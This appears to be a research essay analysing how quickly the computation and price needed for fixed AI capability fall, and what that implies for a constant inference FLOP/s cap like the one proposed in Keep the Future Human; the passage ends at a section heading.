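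They also plotted the price per parameter, which changed relatively little for high-scoring models. Since the price of a token is the number of parameters times the price per parameter, most of the fall in token prices for these models must have come from using fewer parameters. The post lists several ways to do this: mixture-of-experts designs, training small models for longer, and training them to imitate large ones.

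The price trends in the post can be used to check the hardware adjustment. Gundlach and colleagues collected nearly all the prices in May 2025, including those of older models. Every seller was using the hardware of that month, so there is no hardware trend to divide out. Among open-weight models, the lowest price in each score band fell by 7x to 28x a year with release date, with a geometric mean of 11.8x. A regression on all the models with middling scores gave only 3x to 4x a year. The lowest-price trend is close to the densing law, which also follows only the best models, but both are rates per token and don't account for answer length.

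Alibaba's Qwen models show that computation per token can fall sharply while the price per token barely changes. Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model with 72 billion parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, has roughly 3 billion active parameters, which cuts the FLOP per token about 24-fold. The base versions perform about equally well, and the newer model does considerably better when it reasons first. The newer model costs about the same per token, so an estimate of FLOP per token based on these prices would miss the reduction. It costs more per question when it reasons, because it writes many more tokens.

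### Tokens per answer

The FLOP for a task depend on active parameters times tokens, so an answer 24 times longer cancels a 24-fold reduction in FLOP per token. The densing law does not count reasoning tokens, so Xiao and colleagues suggest that future work redefine density as effective inference FLOP divided by actual inference FLOP, which would include them.

Growth in the number of tokens used per task could explain most of the gap between the 11x annual fall in parameters and the 3x hardware-adjusted fall in price. Epoch AI's check on its price study suggested that, among models that set record-low prices without long reasoning, token use roughly doubled each year. At that rate, an 11x fall in parameters becomes a 5.5x fall in FLOP per task. If token use tripled each year, as it easily could have while developers were switching to reasoning models, the fall would be 3.7x, close to the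 hardware-adjusted figure. This comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different tests and periods.

Token counts can also fall. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million output tokens for a score that had taken o4-mini 43 million eight months earlier. How much computation this saved depends on the sizes of the two models, which OpenAI hasn't published:

| Active parameters of GPT-5.2 compared with o4-mini | Fall in FLOP over eight months | Annual factor |
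|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.6-fold | 25x |
| 3 times as many | 2.9-fold | 4.9x |
| 8.6 times as many | none | 1x |

The middle row corresponds to the roughly threefold higher cost per token. It would be the best guess if price followed computation, but the Qwen models suggest that it may not. The table leaves out attention, which accounts for a larger share of the computation in long answers, so the real saving was probably somewhat bigger in every row.

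By the end of those eight months, a newer model could reach the score without a long chain of reasoning. Training had replaced some of the computation at inference, and developers can also do the reverse, using more computation at inference in place of some training.

### Why training computation is a poor substitute

There is more research on the computation needed to train a model to a given level, and people sometimes apply the measured rates of decline to inference. The standard figure is that training computation for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. This figure is based on models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the main training run.

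Later models give much higher rates. These rates come from fitting a line, for each level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, to the models that reached it with less training computation than any before. For releases from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed fell by a median of 16x a year across levels, and by about 60x in a weighted average that gives more influence to levels with better data. Results for single levels range from 2x to 30,000x, so the average is sensitive to which models are included. Excluding Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of computation, lowers the average to 44x but leaves the median at 16x.

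These higher rates apply to catching up with a capability that already exists. A developer doing this can train on the output of stronger models and copy methods that others have shown to work. The 3x figure leaves out those advantages and all training after the main run.

Neither rate carries over to inference. Both kinds of computation grow with the number of active parameters, but training FLOP also depend on the amount of training text, not on the tokens per task:

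training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Suppose a model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, gets the same score as one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion. The first takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train. The second takes 1.7 × 10²³, twice as much, but needs half the computation per token at inference. Someone who measured only training would see the move from the first to the second as a loss of efficiency. The growth in training data from Llama 1 to Llama 3 was partly a trade of more computation in training for less at inference.

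Training computation and model size would fall at different rates even if developers never made this trade. When developers increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, training computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 3x fall in training computation then means only a 1.7x fall in parameters, a 16x fall means a 4x fall, and a 60x fall means a 7.7x fall.

When a model uses reasoning, less computation in training doesn't necessarily mean less computation per answer. The 16x and 60x estimates use each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, without counting the tokens that reasoning takes. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much computation to train as Qwen2.5-72B, so it counts as a tenfold gain on that measure. If its reasoning makes an answer 24 times longer, the computation per answer hasn't fallen.

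## How the rate depends on the capability level chosen

Epoch AI used one method and one set of prices to get its range of 9x to 900x a year, so the choice of test and score alone can change the rate of decline a hundredfold. Its fitted prices imply the annual rates below, where each row is a model whose score served as a threshold.

| Threshold model | Released | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Chatbot Arena |
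|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nov 2021 | 12x | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | 16x | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar/Jun 2023 | 9x | | 18x | | 9x | 9x |
| GPT-4 | Mar/Jun 2023 | 16x | 40x | | 73x | 37x | 76x |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nov 2023 | 36x | 47x | 170x | 160x | | 250x |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | | 870x | 700x | 700x | | 180x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | | 250x | | | | |

Epoch AI rounds the 870x to 900x. The rate mostly rises down each column, but MMLU is a partial exception. The prices of reaching GPT-3's and GPT-4's MMLU scores fell at similar rates, and a16z's two MMLU rates were also close together. On HumanEval, the price of reaching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 71 fell more slowly than the price of reaching GPT-4's lower score of 67.

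### Where 9x and 900x come from

The three trends with a 9x yearly price decline all start from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already cheap. The price of matching its MMLU score of 68.0 fell from $2.00 in March 2023 to $0.07 in October 2024, across six models that each set a record low. Lowering the threshold to GPT-3.5's score of 64.8 keeps those six and adds GPT-3.5 itself, at $20 in November 2022. That one extra price raises the rate from 9x to 16x per year. Greater difficulty can't explain the faster decline, because the 16x rate is for the easier level.

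The 900x line has four models: GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00 in June, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 in September and Phi 4 at $0.12 in December. All four scored at least 53% on GPQA Diamond. The actual price fell 62-fold in seven months, and the fitted line falls 53-fold. The conversion to a yearly rate is

annual factor = (fall over the series)^(12 ÷ months covered)

which gives 53^(12/7), or about 900. The exponent adds five months that nobody had observed and assumes the same pace throughout. If the price had really fallen 900-fold in a year from $7.50, it would have been under one cent per million tokens by May 2025. The cheapest model in Epoch AI's data, at any score, cost seven cents. If the price had simply stayed at $0.12 until May, the fall over the full year would have been 62-fold.

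Annualizing raises any error in the total fall to the same power as the fall itself. Overstating the total fall by a factor of two inflates the annual rate 3.3-fold in a seven-month series, but only 1.4-fold in a 23-month series, such as the one for GPT-4's score on MMLU.

Most of the 900x yearly rate also comes from a single model, Phi 4. A line through the first three prices falls only 31x a year. Phi 4 scored 53%, the same as GPT-4o, and would have been disqualified if it had scored one point less, a difference well within the test's margin of error. The next record-low models would then have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the rate would have been about 150x a year.

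The method also ignores any time after the last record. No model beat Phi 4's price at this level by February 2025, when the data end. Adding a final point at $0.12 for that month lowers the rate from 870x to about 570x. The same correction lowers the 9x rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU score to about 7x.

Most of the highest rates come from lines that cover short periods. Nine of the 21 lines cover 18 months or more, and their rates range from 9x to 76x. The six lines that cover less than 11 months all have rates of at least 180x.

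### Whether prices fell faster everywhere after January 2024

Epoch AI reads the rise in its median rate, from 50x to 200x a year when only models from January 2024 onwards count, as a recent acceleration across tests and levels. Refitting the lines from the published prices reproduces the higher median. It also reveals that the increase was far from general. Nineteen of the lines still have the required four models after the cut:

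| Levels set by | Lines | All dates | From January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 9x to 18x | 3x to 23x |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 37x to 76x | 25x to 760x |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 36x to 250x | 200x to 30,000x |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 180x to 870x | unchanged |

The 30,000x figure comes from four models released within four and a half months, so it is another result of extrapolating a short period to a full year. At the lowest capability levels, the median rate rose only from about 11x to 12x, and the rate fell for three of the six lines. At GPT-3's MMLU score, for example, it dropped from 12x to about 3x.

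GPQA Diamond has an even clearer example. In May 2024, a model that scored 33% cost $0.13 and one that scored 53% cost $7.50. By December, both levels cost $0.12 because Phi 4 was the cheapest model for each. The price of the lower level fell by less than a tenth in those seven months while the price of the higher level fell 62-fold, so a change that affected all prices equally can't explain the difference.

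Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap over a longer period. They sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and fitted a trend to the cost of the cheapest models in each band between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x a year in the lowest. Among open-weight models, the cost also fell faster in the higher bands.

The 1.7x figure probably understates how fast costs fell for someone who needed only a low score. Gundlach and colleagues compared models within each band, so the figure leaves out any better model that was cheaper than everything in the lowest band. Epoch AI's rule would count such a model because it accepts any model at or above the threshold. The trend for the highest band, above 60%, covers little more than a year at most, because no model in Epoch AI's price data reached that score before September 2024.

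Zhu's index suggests that the pattern isn't limited to record-low models. Zhu measures capability in standard deviations and estimates how much each additional one raises a model's price. One more standard deviation made a model about 3.5 times as expensive in the 13 months to February 2025, but only 1.9 times as expensive in the 13 months to July 2026. Prices at the top of the scale therefore fell faster than prices at the bottom. The change is smaller, from 2.2 times to 1.6 times, when Zhu allows for errors in the capability estimates using the method planned in advance.

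Prices of the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell faster above the higher of its two capability cut-offs, at 2.3x a year. This is weaker evidence, because the rate ranges from 1.2x to 4.3x depending on the capability estimates and only seven models were above that cut-off at the start.

There is also little sign of a lasting acceleration since 2024. Roodman and Bye think the average pace has been about the same since November 2021. CatalystNeuro reports that the decline is speeding up, but its main example covers under six months and includes OpenAI's price cut for Luna. Zhu's index was flat over much the same period, though half a year is too short to settle whether the decline is speeding up.

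### Newly reached levels

Roodman and Bye instead describe the pattern by how long ago a level was first reached. The cost of running AI at a newly reached level falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75x a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. They call this half as fast, which is true of the quarterly percentages, but on the logarithmic scale that most of these studies use, the later pace is closer to a third of the first.

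The cost falls less than 75-fold in the first year because the decline is already slowing. If the decline slows evenly between the two rates, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second, or roughly 350-fold over both. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would fall 169-fold over the same two years. The average rate therefore understates the savings on a capability when it is new and overstates them later.

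Epoch AI's older MMLU prices don't follow this pattern well:

| MMLU score | First reached | Fall in year 1 | Fall in year 2 | Fall in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9 | November 2021 | 3-fold | 36-fold | 8-fold |
| 64.8 | November 2022 | 27-fold | 11-fold | |
| 68.0 | March 2023 | 4-fold | 7-fold | |
| 86.0 | March 2023 | 2.5-fold | 83-fold | |

The second year covers only 11 months for the last two rows. The cost fell faster in the first year than in the second at only one of the four levels. This could be chance, since each yearly figure depends on two or three releases, while Roodman and Bye's average draws on many more models and counts tokens.

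Competition is another possible reason. In this data, no other company's model matched GPT-4's MMLU score until late May 2024, 14 months after its release. By then OpenAI's newer models had lowered the price fivefold, to $7.50, and it fell another 42-fold over the next nine months. If prices start to fall steeply when a rival matches a model's score, the steep decline would have started late for the first models and much sooner for recent ones. The age effect that Roodman and Bye measured may therefore be specific to a period when several companies had models close to the best available.

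### Why the explanations are hard to separate

There are three candidate explanations: harder levels fall faster, newly reached levels fall faster, or all prices fell faster in certain years. The trouble is that models reach harder levels later. Suppose the rate of decline depended on all three:

rate = a + b × difficulty + c × age + d × date

Here "age" is the time since a model first reached the level, so the date of first reaching it is date − age. If developers reach harder levels at a steady pace *k*, then difficulty = k × (date − age), and the formula becomes

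rate = a + (c − bk) × age + (d + bk) × date

A researcher can estimate the two brackets but not the three effects separately. A larger *b* fits the data equally well if *c* is also larger and *d* is smaller to match. Adding more models on the same test wouldn't help. Demographers have the same difficulty separating the effects of age, birth year and calendar year.

Uneven progress helps separate the effect of a level's difficulty from the effects of its age and the date. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 came out eight days apart in March 2023, so the levels they set are always nearly the same age. On Chatbot Arena, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating fell 9x a year, while the price of matching GPT-4's fell 76x. Neither age nor date can explain the difference. Difficulty seems a likelier explanation, but both price series end with the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B at $0.07, so the rates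 differ mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo's level started at $2.00 and GPT-4's at $37.50.

A comparison with equal starting prices gives the opposite result, with the price of the easier level falling much faster. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 was the first model to score 71 on MMLU and the first to score 86, so both levels cost $37.50 in March 2023. By October 2024, the price of scoring 71 had fallen more than 500-fold, to $0.07, while the price of scoring 86 had fallen 17-fold, to $2.19.

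Any model that scores 86 also meets a threshold of 71, so the cheapest way to reach 71 can never cost more than the cheapest way to reach 86. If two levels start at the same price, the price of the easier one must fall at least as far. The price of the harder level can fall faster only if it starts higher, and only until the two prices meet. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, the ratio of the highest band's price to the lowest band's shrinks by a factor of 18 each year. If that ratio started at 100, the two prices would meet in about 19 months.

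So for any two fixed levels, difficulty can't make the price of the harder one fall faster forever. The fast-falling levels all still cost well above the price of the cheapest models. That is close to the age explanation, although the relevant age may be the time since the first competitor appeared rather than the first model.

Researchers could check this by putting different tests on one capability scale and looking for levels of similar difficulty that models reached in different years, for instance in mathematics and in chess. They could also keep recording prices at old thresholds, which few studies do for long. If age is what matters, prices at levels that models first reached in 2026 should be falling around 5x a year by late 2028, however hard those levels are. If the calendar matters most, price declines at old and new levels should speed up and slow down in the same months.

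### The first model's premium and the price floor

Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If the later rate of 4.7x a year is ordinary technical progress, and everything above it is a disappearing premium, technical progress alone would lower the cost 22-fold in two years. An even slowdown implies a 350-fold drop over the same period, so the first seller would have to charge about 16 times the competitive price.

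That seems too high to be the whole explanation. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score, a gap of about 8 times, and part of that gap may reflect real differences in quality.

Some premium is likely, though. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, with no matching drop among open-weight models. They suspect that competition caused it. Because of the sudden drop, their regression fits this band badly, and they have little confidence in its trend.

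Early savings can also be technical. The first model to reach a level is often large and not built to be cheap. Epoch AI points out that better training then lets smaller models match it, and that distillation, which trains a smaller model on a leading model's worked answers, speeds this up. Gundlach and colleagues also mention distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible reasons for the faster decline at high scores. These savings are largest at the start, because after a developer has replaced a model of several hundred billion parameters with one of ten billion, few further reductions of that size are possible.

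Something like a price floor then slows the decline further. All 21 of Epoch AI's lines end between $0.07 and $0.18 per million tokens, whatever the threshold. In Ramp's 2026 spending data, GPT-5 nano still had an effective price of $0.07, the same as far less capable models in 2024. Some costs of serving a request, such as networking, billing and support, don't shrink with the model. Companies also have little reason to lower a price that customers hardly notice.

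When prices have a floor, the measured rate depends largely on the starting price and the length of the series. A price that starts at $2 can fall only about 29-fold before it reaches a floor of $0.07, and one that starts at $37.50 can fall about 540-fold. If both take 19 months to reach the floor, the annual rates are 8x and 53x. This explains a good part of the difference between the GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rows in the first table.

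The floor applies to the price per token, so the cost per question can keep falling if models use fewer tokens. The amount of computation small models need can also keep falling after their list prices stop changing.

### Whether equal scores mean equal capability

All of these rates are based on the assumption that a cheap model can replace an expensive one once it reaches the same score. The HumanEval results give good reason to doubt this. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo fully matched GPT-4 in June 2023 at less than a tenth of the price, but in the same data GPT-4 is 18 points ahead on MMLU and 80 rating points ahead on Chatbot Arena. The 37x rate for GPT-4's level on HumanEval starts with this dubious replacement.

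Phi 4, which ends nine of the 21 lines, is a more important case. It equals GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and is well ahead on MATH level 5, with 65 against 48. But in Epoch AI's lists, it ranks above GPT-4 and below GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena, which puts it 30 to 99 points below GPT-4o. By the formula used for chess ratings, people would prefer GPT-4o's answer in about 54% to 64% of direct comparisons. On MMLU, Phi 4 scores below even the original GPT-4.

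Whether Phi 4 matches GPT-4o at a sixtieth of the cost therefore depends on the test. Its results aren't evidence that Microsoft trained on test questions. A small model can be good at reasoning and still store fewer facts, which would fit Li's finding that rare facts take up parameters however good the training is.

Training on leaked test questions biases the measured rate mainly when it raises the scores of newer, cheaper models more than those of older ones. Epoch AI thinks that using knowledge of the tests in training has become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines in its data begin. Inflated scores could therefore account for some of the apparent acceleration.

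Zhu compared models with the same overall capability but different release years, and found signs of leakage in six of the ten tests that link older and newer models. On those six, the compared models got systematically different scores. Leaving the six out lowers the annual decline from 2.1x to 1.4x under one correction for errors in the capability estimates. In Zhu's main version, the decline drops from 1.7x to 1.4x, a change well within the margin of error.

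The evidence for leakage is indirect. Developers reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking tests, compared with 19% on the others, so generous testing conditions could produce similar results. Seven of the ten tests are also older than nearly every model in the data, which rules out comparing models from before and after a test's publication.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions to leak, because people write their own prompts. The rates based on its ratings still range from 9x per year at GPT-3.5 Turbo's level to 250x per year at GPT-4 Turbo's, so leaked questions can't be the main reason that rates differ between levels. But voters may prefer a confident, well-formatted answer to a correct one, and developers can train small models to write that way.

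High scores can also leave out much of what a job requires. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of employees. We can't yet measure a price decline for work like that, because no model has reached that standard at any price.

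## How fast a fixed FLOP/s cap loosens

One proposal for a FLOP/s cap comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), he argues that AI differs from ordinary software because it learns how to reach its goals, and that nobody can reliably predict what it will do or find out why by looking at its parameters. Limiting the abilities of such software seems almost impossible, he argues, but advanced AI also needs a huge amount of computation, which is much easier to control.

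In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit, reportedly 10²⁰ FLOP/s, on how fast an AI system can run inference. The rate limit applies to a whole system of connected neural networks and other software, so a million copies of a model that pass work to each other would share one limit. Two companies with unconnected systems would presumably each have their own.

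A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips is rated at 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, so reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 139 racks, or 10,000 chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough of these chips to fill roughly 27,000 racks, according to Epoch AI. A system that ran at the 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit for a year would perform 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 300 times the EU AI Act's threshold for training.

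Aguirre wants the limits to be hard and as unambiguous as possible so that inspectors can verify them. But models keep improving under a constant limit. An agreement could try to slow that improvement. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, combines limits on training computation with a ban on research that makes AI more capable. An agreement could also lower the limit on a published schedule, which would be just as unambiguous, but setting the schedule requires an estimate of how fast the limit would otherwise loosen.

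### How many copies fit under the cap

The number of copies of a model that can run at once under a cap follows from the computation each copy uses. A copy that generates *v* tokens a second, at *f* FLOP per token, uses f × v FLOP/s. Chips never spend all their rated speed on the model's own arithmetic, so only a share of the cap, the utilisation, is available:

copies = cap × utilisation ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

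At two operations per parameter, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a copy generating 50 tokens a second uses 10¹³ FLOP/s. Chips with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s deliver 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 10% utilisation, which is enough for one million copies. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 4.2 million people with 40-hour weeks.

A speed of 50 tokens a second is realistic, since Epoch AI's spot checks in May 2026 put the leading models at about 30 to 60. The cap allows fewer copies if each one runs faster. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, a leading company runs about a million superintelligent AIs by the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words (roughly 670 tokens) a second. At that speed, the cap would allow only 75,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model.

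The 10% utilisation is harder to justify. Epoch AI estimates that one GB200 rack can serve about 400,000 output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with 32 billion active parameters. The arithmetic for those tokens uses 3.6% of the rack's rated speed. But each request in the estimate also has 8,000 input tokens for the rack to process, alongside 1,000 output tokens. Utilisation is about 32% when both are counted and attention is left out.

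Since the formula counts only output tokens, the right figure for this kind of request is 3.6%, which lowers the number of copies from a million to about 360,000. Epoch AI estimates that increasing the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens per request cuts output 40-fold, which would leave about 9,000 copies. That number is probably too low for real agents, because the estimates treat every request as new, while an agent can reuse much of the text it has already processed.

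The starting number is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 100. This matters a great deal for choosing a cap but much less for estimating how fast the cap loosens, because an error in the starting number changes every later year's number by the same factor.

The number of copies also doesn't fully measure what a system can do, because a newer model may need more or fewer tokens for the same task. Suppose the million copies use 1,000 tokens per task and complete 50,000 tasks a second. A year later, a model with 40 billion active parameters reaches the same score but uses 1,500 tokens per task. The cap now allows 2.5 million copies, which complete about 83,000 tasks a second, so the number of copies has grown 2.5-fold but the amount of work only 1.7-fold.

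The loosening rate is the factor by which the work of fixed capability that fits under the cap grows in a year:

loosening rate = yearly rise in utilisation × yearly fall in FLOP per task

Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins don't appear in this formula, and that rules out using most published price declines without adjustment.

### Five years under a constant cap

If the loosening rate *r* stays constant, the cap allows r^t times as much work after *t* years. To stay equally strict, the cap has to shrink by a factor of *r* each year, which is a cut of 1 − 1/r. The table counts equivalent copies, each doing as much work as one of the original million.

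| Loosening rate | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Yearly cut to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 16 months | 1.7 million | 2.9 million | 14 million | 41% |
| 3x | 8 months | 3 million | 9 million | 243 million | 67% |
| 5x | 5 months | 5 million | 25 million | 3.1 billion | 80% |
| 13x | 3 months | 13 million | 169 million | 370 billion | 92% |

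The four rates are not equally well supported. Only the 3x comes close to measuring computation, because Gundlach and colleagues calculated it by dividing the hardware trend out of the fall in open-weight prices. The 1.7x is their price decline for the lowest-scoring models, the 5x is roughly their price decline for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, and the 13x is Roodman's average decline in the cost of completing a test. These three include the effect of cheaper hardware. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, removing that effect lowers them to about 1.3x, 4x and 10x, and removing any fall in profit margins would lower them further.

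One direct count, the densing law's 11x a year, comes close to the bottom row. But that rate is per token, and longer answers could reduce it to between 4x and 5.5x per task. So 13x is a poor guide to how fast a cap loosens, though it may still describe prices well.

Five years is also a long time to extrapolate, because the data behind the 3x cover 19 months and prices fall more slowly once a capability has been around for a while. If the loosening rate were 5x in the first year and then 4x, 3x, 2.5x and 2x, the total after five years would be 300-fold instead of the 3,100-fold in the table, which is still a very large change for what is supposed to be a hard limit.

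Cutting the cap to keep pace soon leads to small numbers. This is where a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would end up after five years of matching cuts, with the equivalent in GB200 chips at their 4-bit rating:

| Loosening rate | Cap after 5 years | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 700 |
| 3x | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 41 |
| 5x | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 3 |
| 13x | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.03 |

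Inspectors can find a system that needs 10,000 chips, because it fills part of a data center and draws a lot of power. One that needs 41 chips fits in a single rack, and one that needs three fits in a single server. Aguirre's argument that computation is easy to control depends on systems needing a lot of it, so the argument gets weaker as the number of chips needed falls.

A schedule of cuts can also turn out too strict or too loose. Suppose the law divides the cap by three each year. After five years, the cap would be 7.6 times stricter than intended if the true loosening rate is 2x a year, and 13 times looser if it is 5x. Present estimates can't rule out either rate, so it would be safer to remeasure the computation per task every year or two and base the next cut on the result.

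### Rated speed and operations performed

A law could cap either the rated speed of a system's chips or the operations per second they actually perform. At 10% utilisation, chips with a combined rating of 10²⁰ FLOP/s perform only 10¹⁹. In the worked example, a cap of 10²⁰ on operations performed would therefore allow ten million copies, instead of the one million allowed by the same cap on rated speed.

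A cap on rated speed therefore starts out stricter, but it also loosens if utilisation rises. Chips often wait for memory when they generate text, and faster memory shortens the wait without changing the rating. For example, IFP, a Washington think tank, explains that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips contain the same processor, but the H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of fast memory instead of five, and of a more advanced type. A rule based on rated speed would count the two chips as equal.

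Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index takes this into account by comparing chips on their memory and their communication with each other as well as on FLOP/s. Jason Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, then combined it with data on chip sales. His *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, from November 2026, is the source of the 1.8x yearly gain in agent work per unit of computing capacity mentioned earlier. Agent work grew 4.6x, while computing capacity, measured with 8-bit numbers, grew 2.6x.

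An operator that replaced old chips with new ones of the same total rating might have gained roughly this 1.8x without any improvement in the model. The actual gain would depend on the old chips.

Epoch AI's own estimate from May 2026, six months earlier, suggests a much smaller effect. It put growth in rated computing capacity at 3.4x a year and growth in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their memory, at 4.1x. It also modelled how many tokens the world's chips could produce with a fixed model, and that total grew 3.4x a year for both short and long inputs. If that is right, newer chips add almost nothing to the work done per unit of rated speed. The index also includes communication between chips, and the two estimates cover different sets of chips, so both could be roughly correct. Still, the 1.8x comes from a single year, and lawmakers shouldn't assume that it will continue.

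Newer chips can be worse than older ones under a cap on rated FLOP/s. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips has a 4-bit rating 1.5 times that of a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth. Under a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, an operator could have 139 GB200 racks with a combined bandwidth of 80,000 terabytes a second, or 93 GB300 racks with 53,000. For work limited mainly by memory bandwidth, the older chips would be better. Chip companies could respond by designing chips with a low rating and very fast memory for customers near the limit.

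Better software also raises utilisation without new chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's automated optimiser served the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same Nvidia B200 chips. According to DataCentreNews UK, Nvidia credits its own software with up to 5x better performance on GB200 chips within four months, in tests where fast replies mattered most.

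Both claims come from companies selling the product, and both describe favourable cases. A big AI company probably tuned its software long ago, so it would gain less. But the claims make it plausible that ordinary operators could run AI much faster by tuning their software.

This kind of loosening eventually stops. Epoch AI fitted its model of serving to 111 real test runs and found that chips reach about 65% of their rated speed even when arithmetic is the only bottleneck. An operator who starts at 10% can therefore gain at most about 6.5-fold. At 1.8x a year, that would take a little over three years, after which the rated cap would loosen only as fast as a cap on operations performed.

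The 3x rate probably still includes savings from better serving software and faster memory, so it is already closer to a rate for rated speed than for operations performed. Multiplying it by 1.8 to get the loosening of a rated cap would therefore be a mistake. If utilisation improved as fast in 2024 and 2025 as Li found later, the rate for operations performed would be about 1.7x. Over five years, 3x a year compounds to 243-fold and 1.7x to 14-fold.

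#### Which operations count

Number formats complicate both kinds of cap. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a cap based on a chip's 16-bit rating allows around four times as many 4-bit operations, provided the model still works well with them. A cap on "floating-point" operations might not cover a model that uses whole-number arithmetic. US export rules multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so that a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one, and a FLOP/s cap could do the same. Without such an adjustment, each halving of the number of bits loosens a cap based on rated speed once, but doesn't loosen a cap that counts operations.

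Aguirre's accounting rules seem to count operations performed. The appendix on this in *Keep the Future Human* adds up the computation behind each AI output, including inference, preparing the input and training the model. If part of the input came from another AI model, the computation behind that part also counts. The chain stops where a human has made a significant change. When in doubt, the count includes an earlier computation unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence.

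These rules make it hard to evade a limit by splitting a system into parts that feed each other. Faster memory wouldn't change the count, either. A cap worded this way loosens more slowly than a cap on rated speed, but it is harder to verify, because someone has to record what the chips did and inspectors have to trust the record. To check rated speed, inspectors need only a list of chips.

A cap on operations would also change which models developers build. Today they minimise cost and delay, and often accept extra arithmetic to save memory. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version of the text it has read, which needs far less memory bandwidth but requires three to four times as many operations in the attention step during output. Speculative sampling, which uses a small drafting model, raises total throughput 1.6 to 2 times by Epoch AI's estimate, but the arithmetic used on rejected drafts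 is wasted.

Developers who faced a limit on operations would have reason to undo some of these choices. They could store the text uncompressed, skip the drafts and keep more processed text in memory for reuse. They could also make models with more total parameters but fewer active ones. Each change saves operations but raises expenses or slows the model down. A cap could therefore loosen faster in its first years than the historical rates suggest, because those rates come from a period when almost nobody was trying to save operations for their own sake.

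### The cap on the newest systems

Everything so far holds capability constant. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever system is best at the moment on a test rises between 3x and 18x a year. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times more than before.

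Computation per task rises faster than cost per task, because each dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations as a year earlier. If cost per task rises 3x to 18x in a year and profit margins stay the same, computation per task rises about 4x to 23x. Under a constant cap, next year's best system would complete between a quarter and a twenty-third as many tasks per second as today's.

These rates can't be very precise, because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models per test. Their data also include the switch to reasoning models, which greatly raised token use in a short time. But later models can need far fewer tokens, as the FrontierMath comparison showed. Compounding the 23x rate over five years is therefore unjustified.

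More recent evidence confirms that the best models take much more hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once on the AI chips that companies will ship from 2025 to 2027. They estimated 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a fairly cheap open-weight model. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the estimate is 30 to 60 million, according to Epoch AI's summary of the same study. The same chips can therefore run about 32 to 63 times as many agents with the cheaper model. The Fable figure is rough because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models.

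#### Ord's argument and the reply

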